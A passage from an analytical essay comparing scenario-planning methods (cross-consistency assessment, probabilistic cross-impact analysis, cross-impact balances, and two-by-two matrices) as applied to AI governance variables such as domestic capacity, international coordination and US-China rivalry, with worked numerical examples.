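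Recent contacts between Washington and Beijing are weaker evidence. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a dialogue on AI and a communication channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November he also expected them to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

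Three days before that meeting, the Commerce Department had moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese entities rent in overseas data centres. Bessent still said that competition would not affect the military agreement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He was defending his own government's deal, so his assurance is weak evidence. The timing is more informative, because the two powers reached an understanding on a narrow subject in the same week that one moved to tighten restrictions on the other.

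These contacts are not a counterexample to the X, because nothing in the published accounts suggests that any of the commitments is legally binding. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump also used the Shenzhen meeting to oppose global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for safety coordination. By the definitions used here, coordination between the United States and China is still "none". The case for pairing binding coordination with intense rivalry therefore rests on the Cold War precedent, and K is a good rating for that pair.

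### Weak capacity with binding coordination

The argument for excluding this pair was that states will not make or keep serious commitments they cannot enforce at home. It combines two claims, and only the one about keeping commitments is plausible as a general rule.

States sometimes make commitments they can't enforce. Somalia ratified the United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child in 2015, when its government did not control large parts of its territory. Ratification makes a treaty legally binding, but implementing it takes agencies, inspectors and money, which may come years later or never. An AI treaty would therefore count as binding coordination from the day it took effect for the leading AI states.

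Unlike Somalia, the states that host leading AI developers have capable bureaucracies, and their negotiators would know that the other side was watching. But even a powerful state can promise more than its domestic law allows it to deliver. If the United States joined a treaty against publishing the weights of very capable models, the court rulings that Thorlin describes might make the ban difficult to enforce against an American company. If officials in the other host states also lacked the means to inspect their developers, the world would have binding coordination and weak capacity.

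Such a situation may not last. Governments could strengthen their agencies enough to enforce the treaty, or the treaty could lose its force as violations accumulate. Cross-impact scoring addresses the separate question of whether a combination can sustain itself. A scenario describes the world at a particular date, which could easily fall between signature and implementation, so the pair should get a K too.

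The case for excluding the other three corner pairs is even weaker. The reasons already given for keeping no coordination with either strong capacity or low rivalry still hold. Low rivalry can also occur with weak capacity, because friendly relations abroad don't give a government inspectors at home. None of the six X marks is justified, so all 27 combinations return to the box, with warnings on two of the pairs.

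### Where late 2026 falls in the box

The present is a useful test of any set of exclusions, because a morphological box for exploring the future should at least include worlds close to today's.

Rivalry is the hardest variable to classify. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes hand-holding, a brief hug and Trump's praise for his "very special relationship" with Xi, alongside unresolved disputes over AI chips and export controls. Rivalry is defined here by what the powers do, and the chip restrictions are an attempt to hold back China's AI programme, which points to intense rivalry, at least on the American side. But Bessent said China was ordering few of the Nvidia H200 chips it may still buy under licence because it is trying to build its own, which looks more like competition than obstruction. A careful judge might therefore choose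 either "managed" or "intense".

The United States and China have no binding commitments between them, and capacity is probably partial, so the present situation would narrowly survive the workshop's six exclusions. If both countries gained the power to halt any release, capacity would rise to strong while everything else stayed the same. The pruned box excludes strong capacity without coordination, so it would not contain this combination under either managed or intense rivalry. A single change in domestic law on each side could therefore lead to a situation missing from a scenario set built only months before.

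Conner also points out that it is unclear whether the American framework prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. If it does, tighter domestic control could make international testing and inspection harder, so capacity would rise while coordination fell. An axis that merges capacity and coordination would miss this case because it assumes that the two rise together.

### When three values clash but no two of them do

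Even careful judgements about pairs can miss an inconsistency among three or more values. For example, if three people share two chairs, any two of them can sit down at the same time, but all three cannot.

The governance box may contain a clash of this kind between weak capacity, binding coordination and intense rivalry. Weak capacity can go with a binding treaty if the parties are friendly enough not to insist on inspections. Bitter rivals can also sign a binding treaty if each can check what the other is doing. Weak capacity and intense rivalry fit together too. But when rivals suspect each other and neither government can see inside its own developers' data centres, neither can give the other much assurance that it is complying. The satellites that made the missile treaty workable would help little here.

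Ruling out any pair of values in this combination would also remove other combinations, so the group has to strike this one out by hand. This is impractical in larger boxes. Six variables with four values each have 1,280 sets of three values, compared with 240 pairs, so a group that tried to check every set would lose most of the labour it had saved by judging pairs.

### Giving every combination a probability

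The other weakness of an X is that it discards information about likelihood. After participants have judged the pairs, a combination they consider quite probable and one they can barely imagine are both marked as "kept". A K preserves a little of the difference, but it does not show whether a borderline pair is half as likely as one would otherwise expect or a hundredth as likely.

Researchers at Aalto University in Finland have developed a method that keeps this information. Roponen and Salo, in *A probabilistic cross-impact methodology for explorative scenario analysis*, derive a joint probability distribution, which gives every combination its own probability. Experts first estimate how likely each value is by itself. They then estimate a multiplier for pairs of values, defined as

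C = P(a given b) / P(a) = P(a and b) / (P(a) × P(b)).

The multiplier is how many times more likely value a becomes once b is known to occur. It is the same if a and b are swapped, which halves the number of estimates. It does not have to reflect a causal link. Roponen and Salo's example is a heat alarm and a smoke alarm in the same building. Neither sets off the other, but if one is ringing, the other probably is too.

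On this scale, a multiplier of 1 means that the two values are unrelated, and a multiplier between 0 and 1 means that they are less likely to occur together than if they were unrelated. Only a multiplier of 0 means that the combination is impossible, which corresponds to an X. Suppose, for illustration, that binding coordination has a probability of 20% and intense rivalry 40%. If they were unrelated, they would occur together 8% of the time. A multiplier of one third would reduce this to about 2.7%, which is rare but possibly worth preparing for, and an X would reduce it to zero.

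The 2.7% is the total for three combinations, one for each level of capacity. The method assigns a probability to every combination so that the totals match the experts' estimates as closely as possible. It adds one variable at a time, using only the earlier variables relevant to it, which keeps the calculation manageable when there are many variables.

Estimates about pairs do not fully determine the answer, however. Take a simplified box in which each variable has only its two extremes, every value has a probability of 50%, and every pair of values has a probability of 25%. All eight combinations might then be equally likely, at 12.5% each. But the same figures also fit a world in which only four combinations ever occur, each with a probability of 25%:

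- strong capacity, no coordination, low rivalry
- weak capacity, binding coordination, low rivalry
- weak capacity, no coordination, intense rivalry
- strong capacity, binding coordination, intense rivalry

In that world, weak capacity, binding coordination and intense rivalry cannot all occur together, but knowing the exact probability of every pair would not reveal this. The full governance box has the same problem. A distribution over its 27 combinations has 26 free numbers, and the probabilities of all single values and pairs fix only 18 of them.

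When several distributions fit equally well, Roponen and Salo's program starts from equal probabilities and returns a distribution close to them. That starting point is a convention, not evidence about the world. They also show how to search for the highest probability that any fitting distribution gives a chosen combination. Searching for the lowest as well would give a range. In the simplified box, the range for weak capacity with binding coordination and intense rivalry is 0% to 25%. A range that wide would be a reason for the group to discuss the three values together, which the method permits because it also accepts direct statements about larger sets of values.

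To apply the method to the governance box, experts would need to supply nine starting probabilities and up to 27 multipliers, and these numbers should obey the laws of probability. In Roponen and Salo's teaching example, about electricity on an invented island, plausible-looking multipliers give probabilities that add up to 1.014 instead of 1.

Real experts had similar trouble when Roponen and Salo applied the method to 3D printing in the Finnish Defence Forces. The study had 11 variables with three values each, or 177,147 combinations. Specialists from the military and the research community gave judgements on a scale from −3 to 3, which the researchers converted into multipliers from one third to three. One set of answers implied that stable growth in the global industry would make some levels of printing costs more likely and none less likely. This is impossible because exactly one level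 must occur, so if one becomes more likely, another must become less likely. The method handles such errors by finding the closest consistent distribution, and it can identify the estimates that fit worst so that the experts can reconsider them.

That seven-point scale had no score for "impossible", since even the lowest, −3, only cuts a probability to a third. A group using it for the governance box would need a separate way to record true contradictions.

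The Finnish results also show why low probability is a poor reason to discard a scenario. Seven of the variables described conditions outside the armed forces and formed 2,187 combinations. One of these combinations had to come true, but even the most probable one had a probability of only 8.62%.

For AI governance, the starting probabilities may be the weakest part. Nobody has a track record of forecasting binding treaties on advanced AI, and a figure such as 20% could make a guess look more reliable than it is. Roponen and Salo acknowledge that better computation cannot remove the subjectivity of such judgements, and they point to careful methods of questioning experts as the best available help. They also note that some cross-impact methods, such as cross-impact balance, do not use probabilities. These methods are easier to use, but their results cannot go into a formal calculation of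 risk.

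## How does cross-impact scoring test a combination?

Two values can coexist without lasting together. For example, states that cannot inspect their own developers might sign a binding AI treaty that then slowly falls apart. Cross-consistency assessment keeps this combination because it is possible. Cross-impact scoring tests whether it would last. Experts score how strongly each value promotes or hinders the values of the other variables, and a combination passes if these influences keep all of its values in place.

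Cross-impact scoring began as a way to forecast events. Gordon (1994), in *Cross-Impact Method*, dates it to 1966, when Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer asked whether forecasts could draw on people's views of how future events affect each other. They built the idea into a game called Future. Each card described an event and its probability, and players rolled a 20-sided die to see whether it happened. If it did, they turned the card over to see how that changed the probabilities of other events. In 1968 Gordon and Hayward programmed the procedure at UCLA, ran it many times and counted how often each event occurred.

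Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle of the University of Stuttgart developed cross-impact balances (CIB) in 2001 and published a full account in 2006. In *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis*, Weimer-Jehle (2009) recalls that critics had objected to basing complex calculations on expert judgements. CIB doesn't use probabilities and only adds scores and compares the totals.

### Scores, balances and the consistency rule

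CIB starts from the same list of variables and values as a morphological box. Experts then score the direct influence of each value on every value of the other variables, usually from −3 (strongly hinders) to +3 (strongly promotes), with 0 for no influence. They score the effect of rivalry on capacity separately from the effect of capacity on rivalry, so the governance box needs 54 scores, twice the number of cells in its cross-consistency assessment.

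Experts should score only direct influences. If rivalry affects capacity only by preventing treaties, they score the effect of rivalry on coordination and of coordination on capacity, and enter 0 for rivalry on capacity. The calculation already accounts for the indirect effect through the first two scores.

To test a combination, the analyst adds up the scores that each value receives from the chosen values of the other variables. This sum is the value's balance. The analyst also works out the balances of the values that were not chosen, since these are the competitors. A combination is consistent if no chosen value has a lower balance than an alternative within the same variable. In symbols, a combination z is consistent if

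Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, zⱼ) ≥ Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, l)

for every variable j and every value l that j could take. Here Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, l) is the score for the influence of variable i's chosen value on value l of variable j. Because the sign is "greater than or equal to", a chosen value that ties with an alternative still passes.

Weimer-Jehle recommends that the scores for one value's effect on the alternatives of another variable add up to zero, because anything that makes one alternative more likely must make others less likely. This convention doesn't affect the result, because adding the same number to all of those scores changes every alternative's balance equally, so the same alternative still has the highest balance.

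The 2009 paper illustrates the rule with five people who influence each other's opinions on a public question. Each can agree, disagree or be indifferent, which gives 243 combinations, and only two are consistent. Two of the people, Tom and Ray, have the same opinion in both, although neither influences the other directly. Their correlation is therefore calculated from the causal scores, whereas correlation was an assumption in the workshop that ruled out six pairs of governance values because the variables tend to move together.

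### A worked example with eight combinations

A smaller governance box, with two values for each variable, is easy to work through by hand. The scores below are illustrative. Each row is a cause, and each column shows its effect on one value of a variable. The variable's other value gets the same score with the opposite sign, so −2 for binding coordination means +2 for no coordination.

| Cause | Effect on strong capacity | Effect on binding coordination | Effect on managed rivalry |
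|---|---|---|---|
| Strong capacity | – | +1 | 0 |
| Weak capacity | – | −2 | 0 |
| Binding coordination | +2 | – | +1 |
| No coordination | 0 | – | −1 |
| Managed rivalry | +1 | +1 | – |
| Intense rivalry | −1 | −2 | – |

Most of these scores follow from the causal links described earlier. The +2 from binding coordination to strong capacity is based on the assumption that a treaty gives governments a reason to strengthen their agencies. The absence of coordination has no effect on capacity, since a state can regulate its own companies without a treaty. The scores for rivalry are based on the assumption that it weakens capacity.

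One possible combination is strong capacity, binding coordination and managed rivalry. Strong capacity receives +2 from binding coordination and +1 from managed rivalry, so its balance is +3, against −3 for weak capacity. Binding coordination receives +1 from each of the other two values, so its balance is +2, against −2 for its alternative. Managed rivalry receives +1 from binding coordination and nothing from strong capacity, so its balance is +1, against −1 for its alternative. The combination is consistent because each chosen value has a higher balance than its alternative.

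If coordination changes from binding to none and rivalry from managed to intense, strong capacity scores −1 (0 from no coordination and −1 from intense rivalry), while weak capacity scores +1. The other two values still outscore their alternatives, but one lower-scoring value is enough to make the combination inconsistent. If weak capacity replaces strong capacity, all three values outscore their alternatives.

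The next table shows the result for all eight combinations and lists the variables whose chosen value scores lower than an alternative. The last column shows the results when one causal link is reversed, so that intense rivalry promotes strong capacity (+1) and managed rivalry hinders it (−1).

| Capacity | Coordination | Rivalry | Losing variables if rivalry weakens capacity | Losing variables if rivalry strengthens capacity |
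|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Binding | Managed | None: **kept** | None: **kept** |
| Strong | Binding | Intense | Coordination, rivalry | Coordination, rivalry |
| Strong | None | Managed | Coordination, rivalry | All three |
| Strong | None | Intense | Capacity | None: **kept** |
| Weak | Binding | Managed | Capacity, coordination | Capacity, coordination |
| Weak | Binding | Intense | All three | All three |
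| Weak | None | Managed | Capacity, rivalry | Rivalry |
| Weak | None | Intense | None: **kept** | Capacity |

Two of the eight combinations survive in each case, whether rivalry weakens or strengthens government capacity. Strong capacity with binding coordination and managed rivalry survives in both cases. The other survivor has no agreements and intense rivalry. Its capacity is weak if rivalry weakens capacity and strong if rivalry strengthens it.

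These two bad worlds call for different preparations, because in one nobody can make the developers comply, while in the other governments can control their developers but use that control against each other. A team that decided the sign of a single link without much discussion would prepare for only one of these worlds.

### What to do about a disputed sign

Recent American policy provides evidence for both a negative and a positive score. The shift away from safety regulation suggests that rivalry weakens capacity, while the forced withdrawal of Anthropic's models suggests that rivalry strengthens it.

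If experts can't agree on a sign, they can enter 0. *Polycrisis Core Model, v3.0* (Homer-Dixon, 2026), which presents a large CIB model of world affairs, gives 0 three meanings: no identifiable influence, influences that offset each other, or high uncertainty about the size or direction of the effect. If rivalry's effect on capacity is set to 0, strong and weak capacity tie whenever there is no coordination. Three combinations then survive, including both bad worlds. Entering 0 seems the best choice for this link, though running the calculation with each sign would make the disagreement easier to see.

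The result also depends on the score of 0 for the effect of no coordination on capacity. If experts had scored it −2, to mirror the +2 for binding coordination, weak capacity would score higher than strong capacity in a world of intense rivalry without agreements, even if rivalry strengthened capacity. Reversing the disputed sign would then leave the same survivors as in the original example.

More generally, Weimer-Jehle proves that if opposite values always have equal and opposite effects, the mirror image of every consistent combination is also consistent. Experts who fill in a matrix this way, perhaps only because it is quicker, guarantee that any good world in the results comes with its exact opposite. The results then look like the two ends of a merged axis, whatever the individual scores are. Weimer-Jehle's (2023) handbook, *Cross-Impact Balances (CIB) for Scenario Analysis*, lists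 such "bipolar" sets of scenarios among the problems users run into. Experts should therefore score the effects of a treaty separately from the effects of not having one.

### Where an inconsistent combination leads

A losing value is under pressure to change, so the analyst can use CIB to revise the combination step by step. The analyst replaces one or more losing values with the alternative that has the highest balance, recalculates the balances, and repeats until the combination is consistent or the sequence enters a repeating cycle. Weimer-Jehle calls this process succession and describes several rules for choosing which value to change next.

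The combination of weak capacity, binding coordination and managed rivalry is a good test because it describes the period after states sign a treaty but before they can enforce it. If rivalry weakens capacity, as in the original scores, weak capacity scores −3, six points below an alternative at +3, and binding coordination scores −1, two points below an alternative at +1.

- If the value under the most pressure changes first, governments build up their capacity. This leads straight to the consistent combination of strong capacity, binding coordination and managed rivalry.
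- If the variables change in a fixed order, with coordination the fastest and capacity the slowest, the treaty collapses first. Rivalry then becomes intense and capacity stays weak, which is the other consistent combination.
- If all losing values change at once, governments gain capacity as the treaty collapses. After that, coordination and rivalry keep switching back and forth, and the sequence never settles.

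The three cases have identical scores but differ in their assumption about whether governments can hire inspectors before the other side gives up on the treaty. Every succession rule leads to the same set of consistent combinations, but the rule affects how many inconsistent combinations end up at each consistent one.

Inconsistent combinations can also last for years if something outside the matrix supports them. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty bound the United States and the Soviet Union through the hostile early 1980s, yet strong capacity with binding coordination and intense rivalry is inconsistent under the example scores. Binding coordination and intense rivalry each score −1, while a competing state of each variable scores +1. Outside influences could add +2 to each score and make the combination consistent. For example, a shared fear of catastrophic accidents could support binding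 coordination, and a territorial dispute could support intense rivalry. If experts think such influences are important, they should add them to the matrix as variables.

### How much inconsistency to tolerate

A strict test rejects a combination even if one value loses by a single point, which is severe when the scores are rough judgements. Many users therefore also look at near-consistent combinations. They measure how far each chosen value's balance falls below the best alternative, and the largest of these shortfalls is the combination's inconsistency. In the original example, the six rejected combinations have these inconsistencies:

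| Inconsistency | Combinations |
|---|---|
| 2 | Strong, none, intense; strong, binding, intense; weak, none, managed |
| 4 | Strong, none, managed |
| 6 | Weak, binding, managed |
| 8 | Weak, binding, intense |

A tolerance of 1 would admit no more combinations, while a tolerance of 2 would raise the number that survive from two to five. Because the two values of each variable have opposite scores here, changing a score by one point shifts the difference between their balances by two. A tolerance of 2 therefore allows for a one-point error in each variable.

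Of the three combinations admitted by that tolerance, strong capacity with no coordination and intense rivalry is the closest to passing. It would pass if a single score were one point different. The other two each have two losing variables and would need two scores to change. The inconsistency figure does not show this difference because it records only the worst shortfall, so it helps to list every losing variable as well.

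The tolerance should reflect how uncertain the scores are. The 2023 handbook calls it a significance threshold, by analogy with statistics. If each score is typically off by one point and the errors are independent, a balance made up of two scores is typically off by about 1.4 points (√2), and one made up of ten scores by about 3.2 (√10). A larger matrix therefore needs a larger tolerance, though not in proportion to its size. Analysts should choose the tolerance before they see which combinations it admits, or they may be tempted to adjust it until it admits a favourite scenario.

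A related problem is that some consistent combinations are fragile. Kemp-Benedict, Carlsen and Kartha (2019) test for this in *Large-scale scenarios as 'boundary conditions'*, using an invented matrix of trade regimes, security stances and economic performance in which four of the 36 combinations are consistent. They suppose that a lasting outside disturbance can move any variable to a value whose balance is up to three points lower, and then let the combination settle again.

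Two of the four combinations have nationalist trade and a stagnant economy, and differ only in whether states are moderately or highly alert about security. The disturbance can turn either one into the other, so they merge. The two combinations with moderate growth also merge, which leaves two scenarios instead of four. The test could be useful for the governance variables, since a small change in policy or mood is more likely over ten years than none. The size of the disturbance is again a judgement and is only meaningful relative to the scores, so doubling every score would mean doubling the threshold.

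### What each method would wrongly discard

Cross-consistency assessment and CIB can give very different results because the first tests whether a combination is possible, while the second tests whether it would last without outside support. In the full governance box, careful pair judgements gave no grounds for removing any of the 27 combinations, and at most one looked doubtful as a set of three. In the simplified box, CIB removed six of the eight combinations. Most of those six could happen, but their scores imply that they wouldn't last unsupported.

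The main danger in cross-consistency assessment is marking a pair with an X when it is merely unlikely, because no other judgement can restore the combinations this removes. In CIB, a single negative score is less decisive because other influences can outweigh it. However, CIB tends to wrongly discard transitional worlds, such as the years between signing a treaty and being able to enforce it. A government planning for a crisis three years from now may well face one of these. CIB is better suited to identifying which arrangements could still be in place in 2040.

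Even a score of −3 doesn't forbid a pair of values, so a combination containing two values that contradict each other by definition can still pass if enough other influences support it. It makes sense to rule out these pairs with an X first and then apply CIB to the remaining combinations.

CIB handles some clashes among three values better, such as the one between weak capacity, binding coordination and intense rivalry. In the worked example, weak capacity and intense rivalry each lower the score of binding coordination by two points, and the combination has the highest inconsistency of the eight combinations.

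Adding scores works here because the two influences point the same way. It doesn't work directly if one variable changes the direction of another's influence. Rivalry might strengthen capacity in a country that already has competent agencies but weaken it in one where the companies write the rules. Weimer-Jehle proves that CIB can represent any system with a finite number of states, including one like this, but the analyst may have to add auxiliary variables, which would take away some of the method's appealing simplicity.

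### A CIB model with world order and technology

CIB users mostly work on energy, climate and sustainability, according to the *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis Lab* of ZIRIUS, the Stuttgart group that maintains the method's software. Geopolitical applications include one on the Iran nuclear deal, which the 2023 handbook covers, and a much larger model of how global crises interact, built by the Cascade Institute, a Canadian research centre.

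The institute's Polycrisis Core Model has 11 variables with three to five values each, which gives 4.05 million combinations. Four of the variables bear on the politics of AI:

- **Polity type:** strong democracy, illiberal democracy, strong autocracy, weak autocracy, or "nonocracy", meaning severe state weakness.
- **World order:** international fragmentation, multipolarity, consolidated blocs, a multilateral rules-based order, or thick global governance.
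- **Conflict and security:** low violence, widespread non-state violence, civil or proxy war, international war, or great power war.
- **Information technology:** limited, managed or unmanaged rollout.

The others are the economy, inequality, energy, climate, health, food and transport. The team made 1,832 judgements about how these values would influence each other in 2040. For example, they scored the effect of widespread nonocracy on international fragmentation at +3, which resembles the link from weak capacity to no coordination.

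The variables match the governance box only roughly. Polity type includes the form of government as well as its strength. The world order scale mixes the distribution of power with the existence of common rules, so it cannot represent two hostile blocs that share a binding treaty. But because conflict has its own variable, the model can at least distinguish a fragmented world at peace from one at war.

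Homer-Dixon, Lawrence and colleagues (2025), in *Polycrisis Core Model*, list the only 11 consistent combinations for version 2.5. One, which they call the Hope attractor, combines strong democracies, a multilateral order, low violence and a managed technology rollout. Another is a general collapse. The other nine are variations on decline, mostly with illiberal democracies, low growth and some form of war.

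Managed rollout appears in three of the 11. One is the Hope attractor, and the other two are worlds of rival blocs and international war, one made up of illiberal democracies and the other of strong autocracies. Those two look a bit like the bad world in which governments are strong, have no agreements and compete intensely. This suggests that a detailed CIB model doesn't have to tie control over technology to international cooperation.

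However, the support for these two worlds is weak. Nine of the 11 combinations, including both of these, have a consistency value of 0, so in each of them at least one variable's value only ties with an alternative. A one-point change to a single score could make any of the nine inconsistent. The remaining two, the collapse and the Hope attractor, have consistency values of 1 and 2. Homer-Dixon and colleagues expect scoring errors to be unbiased and therefore largely to cancel out. That is a reasonable defence of the general pattern, but it gives little support to a result that depends on a tie.

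Another difficulty is that the scores can measure different things. In Weimer-Jehle's examples, a higher score means a stronger influence, whereas the Cascade team uses it to mean greater confidence that the influence exists. With the Cascade scores, a weak influence that everyone is sure of can therefore outweigh a strong one that they doubt, so the totals are a poor guide to which would prevail in practice.

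The team presents the consistent combinations as the world's most probable futures, but a method without probabilities can't support that claim. *Using Cross-Impact Analysis for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2022) argues that such methods are problematic when the aim is to avoid underestimating a risk. The number of combinations that end up at a consistent one is not a probability either. For the Hope attractor, it was 11,118 in version 2.5 and 51,733 in version 3.0. The team revised its scores between the two versions, but it also changed the succession rule, which alone can alter these numbers.

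By August 2026 the model had ten consistent combinations, nine bad ones and the Hope attractor. *Pathways to the Hope Attractor* (Homer-Dixon, 2026) also reports an experiment in which the team taught Anthropic's Claude how the model works and had it produce its own matrix. Claude's scores were identical to the team's in 40% of cases and within one point in 86%, but its matrix gave only six consistent combinations. Five were bad, and the sixth was nearly identical to the Hope attractor. This was not a fully independent check, since Claude had learned the model from the team, but the good outcome remained despite many small changes to the scores.

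## What is lost and gained by merging the variables into one axis?

Merging gives every combination of domestic capacity, coordination and rivalry one position on a single scale. Several combinations usually share a position, and anyone who sees only the scale can't tell them apart. In a small morphological box, the combinations lost this way are easy to count. It is harder to judge whether the loss matters, because that depends on the decision the scenarios are meant to inform, and merging has advantages in a workshop.

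### Counting the lost combinations

The simplest merged score is the total used earlier, which adds 1 to 3 points for each variable, with low rivalry scoring 3. It sorts the 27 combinations in the governance box into seven totals. Suppose all 27 are equally likely and someone who knows only the total guesses the combination. At a total of 3 or 9 the guess is always right, but at 6 the chance is one in seven. The overall chance of a correct guess is 7 in 27, or 26%.

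The middle totals of 5, 6 and 7 are the least informative about the individual variables, because each variable could still have any of its three values. These totals account for 19 of the 27 combinations.

A two-by-two matrix shows even less, because it includes only the two ends of each axis. If each of the three governance variables has two values, there are eight combinations. The ends of the merged axis cover two of them, the one where everything goes well and the one where everything goes badly, so the other six have no scenario. If the second axis is technology, also with two values, there are 16 combinations and the matrix describes four.

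Where the mixed worlds fall depends on how participants read the matrix. Ramírez and Wilkinson (2014), in *Re-thinking the 2X2 scenario method*, note that practitioners read it either as a grid or as frames. *Exploring the Use of Scenarios*, a guide for practitioners, illustrates the difference. In a grid, the ends of an axis are categories such as "yes" and "no", so a world with strong regulators and no treaty has no place. With frames, the ends are directions such as "more" and "less", so that world falls near the middle, next to other mixed worlds that may have little in common with it.

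### Two worlds with the same score

Two of the seven combinations with a total of 6 are almost opposites:

| Variable | Capable rivals | Powerless friends |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic capacity | Strong (3) | Weak (1) |
| Coordination | Limited (2) | Limited (2) |
| Rivalry | Intense (1) | Low (3) |
| Total | 6 | 6 |

Suppose a government can afford either to build up its domestic AI regulator or to develop ways to verify that states are keeping their AI treaties, but not both.

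In the world of capable rivals, the powers have a few narrow agreements, but each suspects the other of cheating. Better verification could preserve those agreements and make broader ones possible, much as satellites helped with agreements on missile defences in the Cold War. The rivals might refuse to let inspectors in, so some of the money spent on verification could be wasted. Verification is still a better choice than the regulator, because these governments can already halt any release and more inspectors at home would add little.

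In the world of powerless friends, no government sees a lead in AI as a strategic prize, so none has much reason to cheat. The danger is that companies ignore the rules and their governments can't detect it or can't stop them. Treaty inspectors would also need national agencies to give them records and access, so national regulators should be set up before treaty inspections begin.

A rough calculation shows how much a government can lose by not knowing which world it is in. Suppose the right project is worth 10 and the wrong one 2, and the two worlds are equally likely. A government that knows only the total of 6 gets an average benefit of 6 whichever project it picks, while one that knows the separate values gets 10. Splitting the money between the projects also gives 6 if half the money brings half the benefit. The figures are invented, but knowing the separate values helps only when the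 best project differs between the two worlds.

According to Futuribles' *Scenario Building*, planners often use the matrix to check that a policy holds up in a range of environments. Testing this choice at the ends of the merged axis would not reveal the problem. Neither project is urgent at the strong-governance end, and the regulator probably looks better at the weak end because there is no treaty to verify. The group would fund the regulator without considering a world in which that is the wrong choice.

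### The weights behind a merged score

The two worlds tie only because the score gives each variable the same weight. If capacity counts double, the capable rivals score 9 and the powerless friends 7. The powerless friends score higher if rivalry counts double instead. So any claim about which world has stronger governance is partly a judgement about which variable matters more.

Choosing the point values is another judgement. Scoring coordination as 1, 2 or 3 assumes that moving from no binding commitments to limited ones counts as much as moving from limited ones to a treaty among all the leading AI states. Few people would defend that assumption if it were stated openly.

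Workshop participants rarely calculate a score, so they tend to apply these weights by feel. A regulator and a diplomat might place the same world at different points between "weak" and "strong" governance. They could easily think they disagree about the future when they disagree about what strong governance means. A facilitator could expose this in a few minutes by asking everyone to place the capable rivals and the powerless friends on the axis.

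### The case for merging

The two-by-two matrix is the standard tool of intuitive logics, a tradition that grew out of scenario work at Royal Dutch Shell and relies on structured group discussion instead of calculation. Wright, Cairns and colleagues (2019), who work in this tradition, review it in *Scenario analysis to support decision making in addressing wicked problems*. They note that people can process only a few concepts at once, which is a good reason to keep a scenario set small. Four scenarios also suit workshops, since participants usually split into four groups and each group writes one story. A set of 27 stories would be too many for a workshop to write, and few readers would remember them.

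Another advantage is speed. FoAM's workshop guide, *The Schwartz/Global Business Network Approach*, says that a group can complete a matrix in a day or even half a day. It adds that cutting the list to two uncertainties can create tension but sometimes clarifies the core of the problem. *Exploring the Use of Scenarios* advises that scenario work has far more influence when leaders take part, and warns that few things damage it more than leaders being called away. A minister may be willing to attend for a morning but not for three days.

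Judging pairs takes longer than merging the variables into one axis. At five minutes per judgement, cross-consistency assessment of the governance box takes two and a quarter hours, and cross-impact scoring takes four and a half. Adding a technology variable with three values doubles both times.

More judgements also create more opportunities for false precision. In *Socio-technical energy scenarios*, Weimer-Jehle, Vögele and colleagues (2020) collected researchers' experiences with cross-impact balance. The concerns included that the method gives subjective opinions "an air of rigour" and that a consensus score may only reflect a majority vote or the influence of powerful group members. These warnings carry extra weight because Weimer-Jehle invented the method. In *The current state of scenario development*, a review of more than twenty techniques, Bishop, Hines and Collins (2007) consider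 it almost impossible to make valid estimates of how every alternative fits with every other. A merged axis also contains hidden judgements, but readers are less likely to mistake it for a measurement.

The strongest technical argument for merging is that correlated variables partly repeat each other. Suppose someone could measure all three on numerical scales, and every pair had the same positive correlation r after the rivalry scale was reversed. The best single axis would then capture (1 + 2r)/3 of their total variation, which is 67% if r is 0.5, 87% if r is 0.8 and 93% if r is 0.9. With correlations that high, a group might learn more by studying a different uncertainty.

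Wright and Cairns use similar reasoning in their widely used 2011 textbook, quoted in *N-Factorial Scenarios* (Roth, Kiškienė and colleagues, 2024). If a team finds one or more of the four quadrants implausible, they advise it to conclude that its two factors are not independent, combine them into one, and choose a third factor for the free axis. In AI scenarios, that axis could be used for technology.

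### What the case for merging leaves out

Merging correlated variables into one axis, as textbooks advise, can remove a plausible combination along with the implausible one. Suppose a team crosses domestic capacity with coordination and doubts only the combination of weak capacity and binding coordination. If it merges the two variables into an axis from "strong capacity and binding coordination" to "weak capacity and no coordination", it removes that combination, but it also removes strong capacity with no coordination, which the team had not doubted.

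A high correlation would not be enough to justify merging the variables. Nobody has measured r for them, and even if one axis captured 87% of the variation, the other 13% could include the worlds that call for a different decision. The formula weights all variation equally, but a planner cares mostly about variation that changes what to do.

Roth and colleagues argue more generally that standard scenario planning systematically omits potentially critical scenarios because the ends of its axes are not true opposites. In one published matrix on digital transformation, one axis runs from proactive public policy to laissez-faire, and the other from business process management to community and collaboration management. Treating each of the four ends as a separate yes-or-no question gives 16 combinations instead of four. Some may make no sense, but a group has to list them to find out. In AI governance,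 an axis from "national control" to "international rules" would have the same fault, because the world could have both or neither.

Some evidence suggests that discussion groups overlook futures they would have wanted to see. Weimer-Jehle and colleagues point to a few case studies that compared scenario sets from intuitive logics and cross-impact balance, and these seem to confirm that cross-impact balance, the formal method, regularly finds futures that intuitive logics missed. The studies don't establish that planners would have made better decisions with the extra futures, and researchers who work with the formal method did much of the comparing. *Morphological prospection* (Voros, 2009) more directly supports keeping variables separate. It cites research in cognitive psychology suggesting that people assess the future more effectively if they have to examine the possibilities systematically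 before deciding.

Wright and colleagues warn that writing a detailed story can also make participants too confident that it will come true. They add that several scenarios with different chains of cause and effect provide some protection. A merged axis weakens that protection because its scenarios differ mainly in whether governance goes well or badly.

The matrix may also be less easy than it looks. Bishop and colleagues rate its difficulty at 2.6 on a scale from 1 to 4, with 4 the hardest, and morphological analysis at 2.3. Two computer-aided versions that also rate or exclude pairs score 2.5 and 3.0. The gap of 0.3 between the matrix and morphological analysis means little, because the scores average three people's opinions and Bishop and colleagues also call morphological analysis more complicated. Still, the matrix's main advantage seems to be speed. Bishop and colleagues praise its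 balance of sophistication and ease of use for professional audiences, but think two dimensions can hardly ever capture the uncertainties of the future.

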